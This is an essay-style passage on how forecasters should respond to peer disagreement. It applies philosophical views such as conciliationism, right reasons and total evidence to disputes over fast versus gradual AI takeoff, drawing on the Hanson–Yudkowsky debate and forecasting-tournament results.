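These calculations take each person's accuracy as given. Under the independence principle, you must estimate the other person's accuracy without relying on the reasoning in dispute. You may lower your estimate because she was tired or skipped a step that you checked, but not because she reached the wrong answer, if your only evidence that it is wrong is the argument she rejects.

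Without some such rule, you could treat any disagreement as proof that the other person is unreliable. You could decide that someone you had considered a peer isn't one after all, simply because she denies what you believe. Suppose you and a friend disagree about ten questions and never learn the answers. Elga points out that if you counted each disagreement as your friend's mistake, you would end up with a record of ten to nothing in your favour without having learned anything about either of you.

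The principle is harder to apply when a disagreement extends to many related questions. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls, whether doctors may ever stop treating a dying baby, and how large a part rights should play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is unlikely to be right if they disagree about it. She does not count Beth as a peer, so a conciliationist has no reason to tell her to move halfway towards Beth's view.

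This conclusion is uncomfortable because Beth can say the same about Ann. Ann's views on souls and rights probably come from the same outlook as her view on abortion, and a stricter version of the principle would make her set them aside too, leaving her very little to judge Beth by. She knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and well read, but she can't infer much from that about how well Beth answers moral questions. She would have no independent reason to think Beth either less reliable than herself or equally reliable. People who disagree about enough things can safely ignore each other under the looser version, and often can't rank each other at all under the stricter one.

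### Whether takeoff is like abortion

Like Ann and Beth, Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other was wrong about a whole set of related questions. They disagreed about how much computing power AI would need, whether progress would come from a few deep insights or thousands of small ones, and how to think about such questions. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already produced successful predictions, which for him meant mostly economic ones, while Yudkowsky was willing to reason from the evolution of the human brain.

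Christiano and Yudkowsky have more in common. In June 2022, Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, and many of the agreements concerned the danger from advanced AI. But their disagreements about takeoff extend to other subjects, such as how quickly markets find profitable improvements and what we can learn from chimpanzees.

Takeoff differs from Elga's example because events do settle some of the related questions, such as how much computing power useful AI systems require, whereas no experiment will settle whether human beings have souls. A forecaster who wants to judge an opponent fairly can list the related questions on which they differ, cross out those she answered using the disputed reasoning, and check how the opponent did on the ones that events have since settled. For takeoff, this leaves only a few questions.

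### Scoring the 2008 debate

The book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate is the longest record of both sides' predictions. In 2023, one reader went through it looking for claims that the fifteen years since the debate had tested. He asked who would have been more surprised by what happened, someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky, rather than whether each prediction had come true exactly. He thought five questions had fairly clear answers.

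| Question | Hanson in the debate | Yudkowsky in the debate | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before uploaded human brains? | Slightly less likely than not | Likely | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AIs be able to share what they have learned? | Yes, as their designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Hanson |
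| Will an improvement to one AI design help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend on large amounts of computing power? | Yes, together with accumulated knowledge | No, mainly on better algorithms | Hanson |

He concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though a different weighting could make them about equal or put Hanson well ahead. His verdicts were also open to dispute. He called the question of shared learning a clear win for Hanson, because networks trained for one task are often useful for another. Other readers gave it to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train new systems from scratch.

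Some of the best-known claims could not be scored. Hanson thought AI would need humanity's accumulated knowledge, and Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as strong support for his view. Large language models then learned from vast amounts of human writing, as one would expect on Hanson's view. Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate for something like the broad abilities of GPT-3, a language model with a fairly simple design. The reader searched the text and found a prediction that human-level AI would have broad abilities, but no prediction that its design would be simple.

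A score of three to two is no basis for ranking anyone, because five decided questions can't split more evenly and the two about sharing are nearly the same question. The result on computing power is more informative than the total, because the fast takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008 relied on his answer. He imagined a small team making a few discoveries and then building an AI in a basement that could reprogram itself. He gave a rough estimate that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind of human intelligence, and he thought a machine from 1996 might be enough. That scenario now looks much less likely, but a sudden leap could still happen at a company with enormous data centres.

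### What selected mistakes can show

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's record over a longer period in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many people were adopting this view out of respect for him. He advised them to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

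Garfinkel gave six examples in support. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The other four were Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, two cases in which he had, in Garfinkel's view, overrated arguments for AI risk, and his failure to acknowledge this record publicly.

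Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full review would give a better impression. That selection limits what the examples can show about Yudkowsky's general accuracy. Imagine two writers who have each made 100 checkable predictions, one with 80 right and the other with 50. A critic looking for six bad mistakes would be about equally likely to find them in either record, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and we can't use the mistakes to judge who is better.

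The examples are better evidence of a habit of basing work on dramatic and confident beliefs about technology. Garfinkel later explained that he had started with the impression that such a belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He chose the examples to represent those beliefs, but dropped the claim when he realised he couldn't show that they were Yudkowsky's main ones. If he had shown this, the list would have been a nearly complete record of a small and relevant class of predictions, and therefore much stronger evidence.

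In the replies, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that people who break new ground in a difficult field will always have mixed records, and that others look better mainly because they haven't made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still give his ideas unusual weight. Rohin Shah replied that someone who has to make a decision also needs accurate probabilities. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, as Shah had heard Yudkowsky believed, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the probability is 50%, it makes a lasting difference in half the cases. A funder's choice between AI safety and pandemic prevention could easily depend on which figure she accepts.

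Both replies are reasonable because they concern different abilities. Someone may be exceptionally good at noticing possibilities that others miss but no better than others at estimating how likely those possibilities are. Christiano could think Yudkowsky is better than he is at the first and worse at the second. When they disagree about a probability, the second ability determines whether they are peers.

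### The test of experts and superforecasters

The best systematic evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics or superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). They answered questions about threats to humanity and had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively.

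By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure of AI progress | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
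| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts' probabilities for the four outcomes were about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Much the same improvement in AI systems produced all four outcomes, so we can't multiply these ratios as if the outcomes were independent, which would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. If we treat the outcomes as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

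The results on climate technology are a further reason for caution. The experts in that field expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual figure was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts may generally be optimistic about their own field, which could partly explain their advantage on AI.

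Across all 38 questions, the experts in their own fields and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, though it didn't clearly beat the trend rule either.

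Short-term accuracy also revealed little about who was right in the long term. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute says the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. The institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. If the most accurate participants had clustered around one view, an onlooker would have had a reason to favour it.

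Other tests show similar errors, though not for every group of forecasters. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most and still did so in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the crowd forecast from the website Metaculus were the best calibrated (their probabilities best matched how often the predicted events happened). An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that they neither overestimated nor underestimated progress overall.

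Forecasters have done fairly well over a single year. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The median forecast was about 13 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

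These results show that AI improved faster than many people expected, but they don't favour a fast takeoff over a gradual one, because smooth but steep progress would also have produced them. They are evidence about who understands the pace of AI research, which is only part of the question.

### What each kind of standing is worth

Knowledge of AI seems to help, since the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the AI outcomes as the superforecasters did. But Christiano's test also depends on how companies, regulators and the rest of the economy respond to AI, and a machine learning researcher has no obvious advantage in predicting that. An economist might have one, but would be at a disadvantage in predicting how soon AI can do AI research.

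General forecasting skill helps people avoid the overconfidence that Garfinkel attributes to Yudkowsky. Skilled forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which works well when the future resembles the past. The trend rule did well in the tournament because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't occur. Takeoff would depart from past economic trends on either view, so general forecasting skill probably helps less with takeoff than with an ordinary political or economic question.

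People who have spent years on arguments about takeoff know the objections and replies, and are less likely to overlook an important possibility. But they have no past takeoffs to check their forecasts against, so they can defend the same mistake for decades. Pioneers may also be attached to their own theories, and may have adopted them before the evidence justified it. A newcomer should take a veteran's list of considerations very seriously, but give somewhat less weight to the veteran's probabilities.

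Onlookers who can't assess the arguments themselves can use some further evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence for identifying experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, how others assess their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. For takeoff, agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks if many of them took their view from the same few writers. Interests can also bias forecasters in different ways. A company may profit from the belief that its product will soon transform the world, and people who have devoted their careers to preventing a sudden catastrophe have their own motives for thinking it likely.

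### When the record is too thin to rank anyone

Often none of this is enough to tell whether the other forecaster is better than you, worse or equally good. The encyclopedia compares such cases to guessing people's weights. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you should make the same decisions as if their weights were equal. Similarly, you should respond to a forecaster you can't rank against yourself much as you would to a peer.

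Suppose you know that one of you is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, but not which. When you disagree, you have a 79% chance of being right if you are the better forecaster and a 21% chance if you are the worse one. Since the two possibilities are equally likely, your overall chance is 50%, the same as for peers. But a little evidence about which of you is better could move you away from 50%, whereas it would hardly affect a judgement based on a long record like Janice and Danny's.

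If you think you have an advantage, it helps to write down your reasons before reconsidering the takeoff arguments, and to ask whether those reasons would persuade someone with no view on takeoff. You can then estimate how likely you are to be the one who is right, and work out how accurate each of you would have to be for that estimate to hold. If your errors are independent, 60% is a modest claim, because it would be correct if you were right 80% of the time and the other person 73%. But 95% would mean that, if you are right 90% of the time, the other person is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Very few people who have studied takeoff could honestly claim such an advantage over someone else who has.

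## Deciding whether the disagreement should lower your confidence

Suppose a forecaster has made sure that she and an opponent mean the same thing by "fast takeoff", and she can find no good reason to think either of them is more reliable. Her only new information is that the opponent has reached a different answer, and she has to decide whether that alone should make her less confident.

Philosophers call this kind of information higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well you have reasoned rather than about the question itself. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, the philosopher Martin Justin gives the example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and is 99% sure she is right. Her co-pilot points out that at their altitude they may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots with hypoxia get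 such calculations right only half the time. If she puts the chance that she has it at 30%, her confidence should fall to about 84% (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5), although she has learned nothing new about the fuel. Conciliationists think we should treat a peer's disagreement similarly.

### The case for moving

In the best-known example, two friends who often dine together always add a 20% tip, split the bill evenly and work out their shares in their heads. When their answers have differed, they have checked with a calculator, and each has been right equally often. Tonight one is confident that they owe $43 each, and the other says $45. Neither seems especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other. David Christensen concludes in *Disagreement as Evidence* that the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and think $45 about as likely.

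As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the friends should compromise on how confident to be in each answer, not on the answer itself. So they shouldn't settle on $44. Similarly, if one forecaster expects takeoff to last a month and another expects ten years, their disagreement gives neither a reason to expect five years.

We have seen why you shouldn't count every disagreement as the other person's mistake. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that even a milder preference for your own answer has absurd results. Suppose two friends think they are equally good at judging horse races, but they disagree about 100 races, and one gives himself a 70% chance of being right each time. He would be more than 99.99% sure that he had the better record, without having learned the result of any race.

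Justin argues that learning that a peer disagrees should lower a forecaster's confidence, even if she always knew it could happen. In Justin's example, two copy-editors count the mistakes in articles. In 80% of cases they agree and are right, in 10% they agree and are wrong, and in the other 10% they disagree, with each right in half of those cases. Before they compare notes, each should be 85% confident, which already allows for the possibility of disagreement. If they find that they disagree, each should drop to 50%, and if they agree, each should rise to about 89%.

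Takeoff forecasters have been divided since 2008, and lasting disagreement across a field is a further reason for doubt. Christensen notes that reliable methods of inquiry tend to produce agreement. If the people in a field remain divided, their methods are probably not very reliable, and anyone working there needs a reason to think they are an exception. For example, if two people give opposite answers to half of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so on average they are right at most 75% of the time.

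### Whether good reasoning protects you

In the restaurant, one friend may have done the sum correctly. Thomas Kelly, whose definition of a peer we met earlier, argued in 2005 that this makes all the difference. Under his right-reasons view, the person who assessed the evidence correctly should keep her opinion, and the person who got it wrong should change his. Applied to takeoff, the argument runs as follows:

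1. Before the forecaster hears of the disagreement, her evidence consists of the arguments about takeoff.
2. Afterwards she also knows that one competent person (herself) drew one conclusion from those arguments and that another competent person drew the opposite one.
3. These two facts have equal weight, so they cancel out.
4. Only the original arguments remain, so she should believe whatever they supported in the first place.

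The weak point is step 1. Before she met her peer, the forecaster's confidence already rested partly on knowing that she was competent and had reached her conclusion. If the peer's opinion cancels that support, she has less than she had before, just as the copy-editors drop from 85% to 50%. Kelly himself later gave up the argument. He decided that two competent people's opposite conclusions remain part of the evidence and together give some reason to suspend judgement.

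Michael Titelbaum still defends the right-reasons view. He holds that a false belief about what is rational is always a rational mistake, so misleading evidence about your reasoning can never make a correct response to the arguments incorrect. A serious drawback of this view is that it implies you could be right to keep a belief that all your peers and superiors reject. It also does little to help the two forecasters, because each will think that she is the one with the right reasons.

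In 2010 Kelly replaced his earlier position with the total evidence view, under which both the arguments and the peer's opinion count. He describes two people who study evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3 in some hypothesis. Both misjudge it badly, arriving at 0.7 and 0.9, and when they meet they split the difference at 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that 0.8 is the reasonable credence, since the evidence justified only 0.3. But Croce explains that if the evidence strongly supports your belief, you need to revise it only slightly when a peer disagrees.

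Conciliationists reply first that misleading evidence is still evidence. If a logician makes a subtle error in a proof and a capable colleague also misses it, the logician can reasonably be quite confident in the proof, even though it is invalid. They also reply that people can respond well to new information and still end up with a bad belief. Suppose a man hears a bump in the night and foolishly decides that there is an intruder upstairs or downstairs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and infers that the intruder is downstairs. His inference is sound, but he still has no good reason to believe there is an intruder. Similarly, Kelly's pair may have responded correctly to each other while keeping their original error.

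Kelly is surely right that the quality of the arguments still matters when somebody disagrees. But a forecaster can judge that quality only by using the same reasoning that her peer's disagreement has called into question. She can recheck the arguments and correct any mistakes she finds. If she finds none, she is in the same position as a diner who has redone the sum in her head and got $43 again, while her friend has redone it and got $45.

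### Whether your own view has a special status

Conciliationists often compare peers to instruments. If two equally reliable thermometers read 72 and 75, you have no reason to trust the 72 just because that thermometer is yours. David Enoch, as Justin reports, objects that you cannot treat yourself as one instrument among others, because you have to start from your own beliefs and ways of reasoning when you think about a question. If you believe Horse A won a race and your friend believes Horse B did, then from where you stand you are comparing the fact that Horse A won with your friend's belief that it didn't, rather than comparing two beliefs, and you may count your friend's belief as a mistake.

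Enoch thinks you should become less confident in the disputed claim and in both your own and your friend's reliability, but lose more confidence in your friend's. He knows this leads to the result Elga calls absurd. He accepts it because he thinks the alternative, trusting ourselves only as far as our track records justify, would soon lead to general scepticism.

Justin replies that Enoch counts the same disagreement twice, as a sign of both his own mistake and his friend's. This objection isn't decisive, because you could put a 60% chance on your friend being wrong and a 40% chance on your being wrong without counting anything twice. But you would need a reason to say 60% instead of 50%, and "this belief is mine" doesn't seem to be one. If it were, a beginner could use it to dismiss an expert. You can also trust your own faculties in general and still take seriously the evidence that one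 of you has made a mistake this time.

Peter van Inwagen offers a related defence of holding firm, which appeals to private evidence. Someone who has trained large AI systems for years may have a feel for how they improve that she can't put into words, so her peer can't have taken it into account. Richard Feldman replies with an example in which two people look out of a window at a college lawn. One seems to see the dean there, and the other seems to see nobody. Neither can share what he sees, but both should become much less sure. An economic historian may likewise have a feel for how slowly new technologies spread, so private evidence supports holding firm only if you have reason to think yours is better than the other person's.

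### When the other answer is absurd

Some disagreements do seem to call for holding firm. Elga discusses another bill, also from Christensen, in which you work out that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says it is $280. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and thinks she would have no reason to become less confident. On her justificationist view, the right response depends on how strong your justification was before the disagreement. You should lower your confidence a lot if your justification was ordinary, as with mental arithmetic in a restaurant, but little or not at all if it was very strong, in which case you should conclude that the other person is not your peer on this question.

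Lackey also points out that you know more about yourself than about your colleague. You can be fairly sure that you are sincere, alert and not joking, but less sure that he is. Conciliationists can accept this. Christensen considers two diners who have each apparently checked the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and who still announce $43 and $45. Two people who did all this carefully and honestly would be extremely unlikely to disagree, so something odd has probably happened. Each diner can rule out most odd explanations more easily for herself than for the other, so she can favour her own answer without relying on the disputed sum.

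Elga deals with the $280 bill in a similar way. Before doing any arithmetic, you could have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, you would probably be right. When that happens, you may rely on that judgment. But if you then learn that your friend finds your answer equally insane, and that each of you has had to back down in about half of such disputes, you should think the two answers equally likely to be right.

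High confidence beforehand isn't enough by itself, as another of Christensen's examples shows. Your friend has one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. The ticket carries three numbers that add up to the one entered in the draw. You add them, see that the total doesn't match the winning number, and are even surer than before that the ticket has lost. Then your friend adds them and shouts, "I won!" Suppose that each of you makes a mistake in 1% of such sums, that a mistaken total is equally likely to be any of the million numbers, and that your friend is not joking. There are two main ways to get this result:

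- The ticket won and you made a mistake, with a probability of about 1/1,000,000 × 0.01.
- The ticket lost and your friend's mistake happened to produce the winning number, with a probability of about 0.01 × 1/1,000,000.

You were nearly certain you had lost because winning is rare. But a mistake that looks like a win is just as rare, so when you see an apparent win, your confidence that you lost should fall to about 50%.

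Forecasting takeoff is much more like working out the ordinary restaurant bill than like adding 2 and 2, and it may be harder than the bill. Each side sometimes finds the other's expectations bizarre, but neither has a record of being proved right by events in such disputes.

### When the evidence allows more than one answer

A peer's different answer shows that someone has reasoned badly only if there is just one reasonable answer. Permissivists think the same evidence can allow more than one reasonable credence, so two people may disagree while both are reasoning well.

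In some scientific disputes, the evidence plausibly fits more than one interpretation. *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) cites a controversy from 1975, when one group of physicists claimed to have detected a magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, and another group rejected the claim. Sociologists who later studied the case concluded that the data fitted both interpretations equally well. Forecasters of AI takeoff have at least as much freedom in interpreting their evidence. One may start from the history of economic growth and another from the evolution of the human brain, and the evidence doesn't determine how much weight to give each.

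Conciliationists reply that a reasonable answer can still be inaccurate. The restaurant friends should adjust their confidence because at least one of their answers must be wrong, even if neither friend reasoned badly. Cocchiaro, Trpin and Justin adopt this reply from Christensen and others. Two forecasters who give probabilities of 0.9 and one third may both be reasonable, but once the takeoff happens, one will turn out to have been further from the truth, and neither yet knows which.

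Permissivism gives a forecaster only weak grounds for staying at 0.9, though it does allow that she and her peer can disagree without her having reasoned badly. She can say that her credence is likely to be more accurate, judged from her own starting point, but her peer can say the same about his. If she also admits that she could just as reasonably have begun from his starting point, it is hard to see why she should expect hers to lead closer to the truth.

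### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

Peer philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so a conciliationist who follows her own advice should become less confident in it. If enough of her peers reject it, she should give it up.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that this refutes any view that requires you to move toward the other person's opinion in every disagreement. He recommends doing so on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement, because he thinks a fundamental principle about how to form beliefs has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. Critics call the exception arbitrary, since the reason for compromising about restaurant bills seems to apply equally to philosophy.

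Others think the objection proves less than it appears to. Christensen draws a comparison with a modest rule that almost everyone accepts. You should give up a belief you formed after ten minutes' thought if 1,000 people, most of them much smarter and better informed than you, have thought hard about the question and independently reached the opposite conclusion. If 1,000 such people rejected the rule itself, you would have to stop believing it, but that possibility doesn't show that the rule is false.

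Justin adds that the objection has less force when beliefs come in degrees. In 2024 the philosopher Dixon argued that any defence of conciliationism will almost certainly undermine itself, because peers will disagree with some step in it. Justin replies that you may still be fairly confident in conciliationism after adjusting for that disagreement. Suppose eight philosophers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two have a credence of 0.1. If all ten adopt the average, they end up at 0.66. This reply depends on how opinion happens to be divided, so it wouldn't help a conciliationist in a department where most philosophers reject the view. But it shows that disagreement about conciliationism need not lead its supporters to abandon it.

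### The threat of scepticism

Well-informed people disagree about nearly everything in politics, religion and philosophy. If we should always give ground to well-informed people who disagree with us, we may have to give up most of our opinions on these subjects. Elga answers that people who disagree about them are often like Ann and Beth, who disagree about so much that neither has to treat the other as a peer.

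Christensen isn't sure that this answer works. If Ann believes that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and that these qualities help people find the right answer, she has some reason, independent of the dispute, to take Beth's view seriously. But he also sees a danger in requiring people to set aside every disputed belief. If someone challenged virtually everything you believe, including that you are a reliable thinker, you would have nothing left with which to judge him. Christensen suggests that you should lower your confidence only to the extent that you have strong positive reason to think the other person is likely to be right. You could then safely ignore the person who doubts everything, but not a takeoff forecaster whose knowledge and good sense you have seen for yourself.

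Most steadfast views are harder to defend when many peers disagree with you, because even if you have some reason to favour yourself over one peer, it is much harder to favour yourself over many. Elga imagines that 99 people, all as good at arithmetic as you are, independently get the same answer to a sum and you get a different one. You should become extremely confident in their answer. On a controversial subject, your view may be in the minority, and whatever you find special about your own perspective will not outweigh all the others.

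Scepticism is also less alarming in forecasting than in philosophy. A philosopher who suspends judgement about free will no longer has a position on it, but a forecaster who lowers her probability from 0.9 to 0.6 still has a definite opinion and can use it to choose what to prepare for.

### Whether inquiry needs people who hold their ground

Even if holding firm makes an individual less accurate, it may help everyone else. The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Kirk Lougheed have defended versions of this idea. If all researchers lowered their confidence as soon as a peer disagreed, a field might settle on the wrong theory before anyone had explored the alternatives. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite computer models in which scientists who resist strong evidence against a favoured theory prolong disagreement, and so prevent the community from agreeing on a mistake. Joseph Priestley, for example, kept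 defending the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, despite strong evidence against it.

Cocchiaro and Trpin's main example is from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson, who advised the British government, and Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, disagreed about how deadly the virus was and whether lockdowns would save many lives in the long run, and neither changed his mind. Cocchiaro and Trpin think both men may well have acted rationally, because their firmness encouraged different lines of research and helped bring about a test of two strategies. They also acknowledge the downside, citing studies that found stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden.

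They don't think one rule fits every disagreement. If two friends glimpse a distant car and disagree about whether it was a Jeep or a Land Rover, they will get no further evidence, so both should become less confident. If two teams disagree about the cause of a rare disease, each should continue its own line of research until the evidence can settle the question.

The argument is a better guide to what people should work on than to what they should believe. A mathematician can spend a year trying to prove a conjecture that she thinks has only a 40% chance of being true. A forecaster can likewise keep developing the best case for a fast takeoff after becoming less confident that one will happen. People may work harder on theories they firmly believe, but a government or funder that relies on her forecast needs her most accurate probability, even if a higher one would motivate her more.

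### The modesty debate

People who make forecasts about AI have had their own version of this debate. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a medical doctor, defended what he called epistemic modesty. He argued that your own view deserves no more weight than that of anyone else equally likely to be right, and that on most questions you should defer to the expert consensus. Defenders of modesty sometimes compare each person's brain to a sealed receiver that produces opinions. You got yours at random, they argue, so you shouldn't start by assuming it works better than average.

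Yudkowsky attacked this position in the same year. He said that because he had studied probability theory and common errors of reasoning, and had practised avoiding those errors, he expected to do somewhat better than people who had not. This did not require him to assume he had a better brain, and ignoring it would throw away relevant evidence. He also argued that advocates of modesty don't follow their own rule. Many of them do not believe in God, though most people in the world do. When they say the majority is mistaken about this, they are using their own judgement about when to defer, which they tell others not to do.

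A defender of modesty can answer that we should defer only to reliable people. This is sensible, but Yudkowsky is right that someone still has to judge who is reliable.

Yudkowsky did sometimes let a disagreement lower his confidence. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to avoid the sunk cost fallacy. He wanted to write a careful script for local discussion groups, and she wanted to improvise with volunteers. She understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he thought he was more likely to be right. After two months of work, his script failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. He also occasionally reconsidered one of Bostrom's ideas about AI that he thought was not very useful, because Bostrom still took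 it seriously.

Lewis and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about how to treat a peer than about how many people deserve that treatment. Yudkowsky gave it to a few individuals who had surprised him by being right, while Lewis thought we owe it to many more people.

### A forecaster at 0.9 and a peer at one third

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 in a fast takeoff and learns that someone she considers a peer has a credence of one third. The table shows how she should respond under each view. It uses the simplest form of conciliationism, in which both peers move to the midpoint between their credences.

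| View | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Conciliationism | Move to about 0.6 |
| Right reasons | Stay at 0.9 if the arguments support it, and otherwise adopt whatever credence they do support |
| Total evidence | Move less than halfway if the arguments support 0.9, and more than halfway if they support a figure well below 0.6 |
| Enoch's view | Move down, but probably less than halfway, and think somewhat less of the peer's reliability |
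| Lackey's view | Move substantially, unless her case was extremely strong before she learned of the disagreement |
| Permissivism | Possibly stay at 0.9, if both credences are reasonable responses to the evidence |

Arguments about takeoff have many steps, which is a strong reason for a forecaster to lower her confidence when a peer disagrees. Suppose a fast takeoff depends on six conditions, such as that AI can take over all of AI research and that a chip shortage doesn't hold it back. If she gives each condition a probability of about 98.3%, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all six is about 90%. If her peer gives each about 83.3%, he gets one third. They might hardly notice their disagreement at any single step, and a slight but consistent bias could explain the whole difference. According to Bensinger, a gradual takeoff also needs many conditions, so forecasters who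 expect one can make the same kind of mistake.

Another reason to lower her confidence is that she has no past takeoffs to learn from, so her feeling of certainty is poor evidence that she is right. The same lack of feedback makes her peer's estimate of one third less informative. She should treat the disagreement partly as a sign that people are bad at answering this question, and move towards the credence she would have had without her detailed argument, even if that isn't exactly towards her peer's estimate.

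Three features of the question favour keeping her confidence where it is. Reasonable people can start from different historical comparisons, so her peer's forecast isn't clear proof that she reasoned badly. She may also have evidence that he lacks, such as unpublished results from an AI company, and until she can share it, his disagreement counts for less. Finally, more evidence about the automation of AI research will arrive over the next few years, so it is useful for capable people to keep developing both forecasts. As with the two medical teams, though, this last point is mainly a reason to continue her research, which she can do with lower confidence in her forecast.

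She should lower her confidence from 0.9. To stay there, she would have to trust either that her arguments support 0.9, which her peer denies, or that her starting point is more likely than his to lead to the truth. She doesn't have to settle the philosophical debate first. If she thinks the conciliationists' 0.6 and the steadfast view's 0.9 are equally likely to be the right response, 0.75 is a natural compromise.

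## Calculating how far to move and which forecast to report

A forecaster who decides to revise her credence because a peer disagrees needs a rule for combining the two credences. Three rules are common, and they give quite different answers. The imaginary pair from earlier have credences of one third and 0.9 in a fast takeoff, or odds of 0.5 and 9.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
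| Average the credences | (1/3 + 0.9) ÷ 2 | 0.617 |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | √(0.5 × 9) = 2.12 | 0.680 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.818 |

All three rules give the peers equal weight as Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) define it in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, which requires only that the result stay the same if the two forecasters swap credences. A forecaster who says "I give my peer's view the same weight as my own" could therefore still end up at either 0.62 or 0.82, depending on which rule she uses.

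### Multiplying the odds

Under the third rule, the first forecaster treats her peer's report of 0.9 as an observation and updates on it as she would on any other evidence. Easwaran and colleagues show that she should multiply her odds by her peer's if the likelihood ratio of his report equals his own odds, which are 9. That ratio would be reasonable if he started from an even chance, gathered evidence that she has not seen, and judged it well. Multiplying then combines his evidence with hers. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that a layperson can sometimes use the same rule to resolve a disagreement between experts. An onlooker with no evidence of her own has odds of 1, and after hearing both forecasters she would reach odds of 1 × 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, or a probability of 0.818.

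Multiplying odds differs most from averaging credences when two people lean the same way. Two peers at 0.7 and 0.8 average 0.75, but their odds of 2.33 and 4 multiply to 9.33, a credence of about 0.90, which is higher than either peer's original credence. Christensen gives a case where this seems right. A doctor is 97% sure of a dosage, and a colleague who works it out independently is 96% sure of the same one. The first doctor should become more confident, and multiplying the odds takes her above 99.8%.

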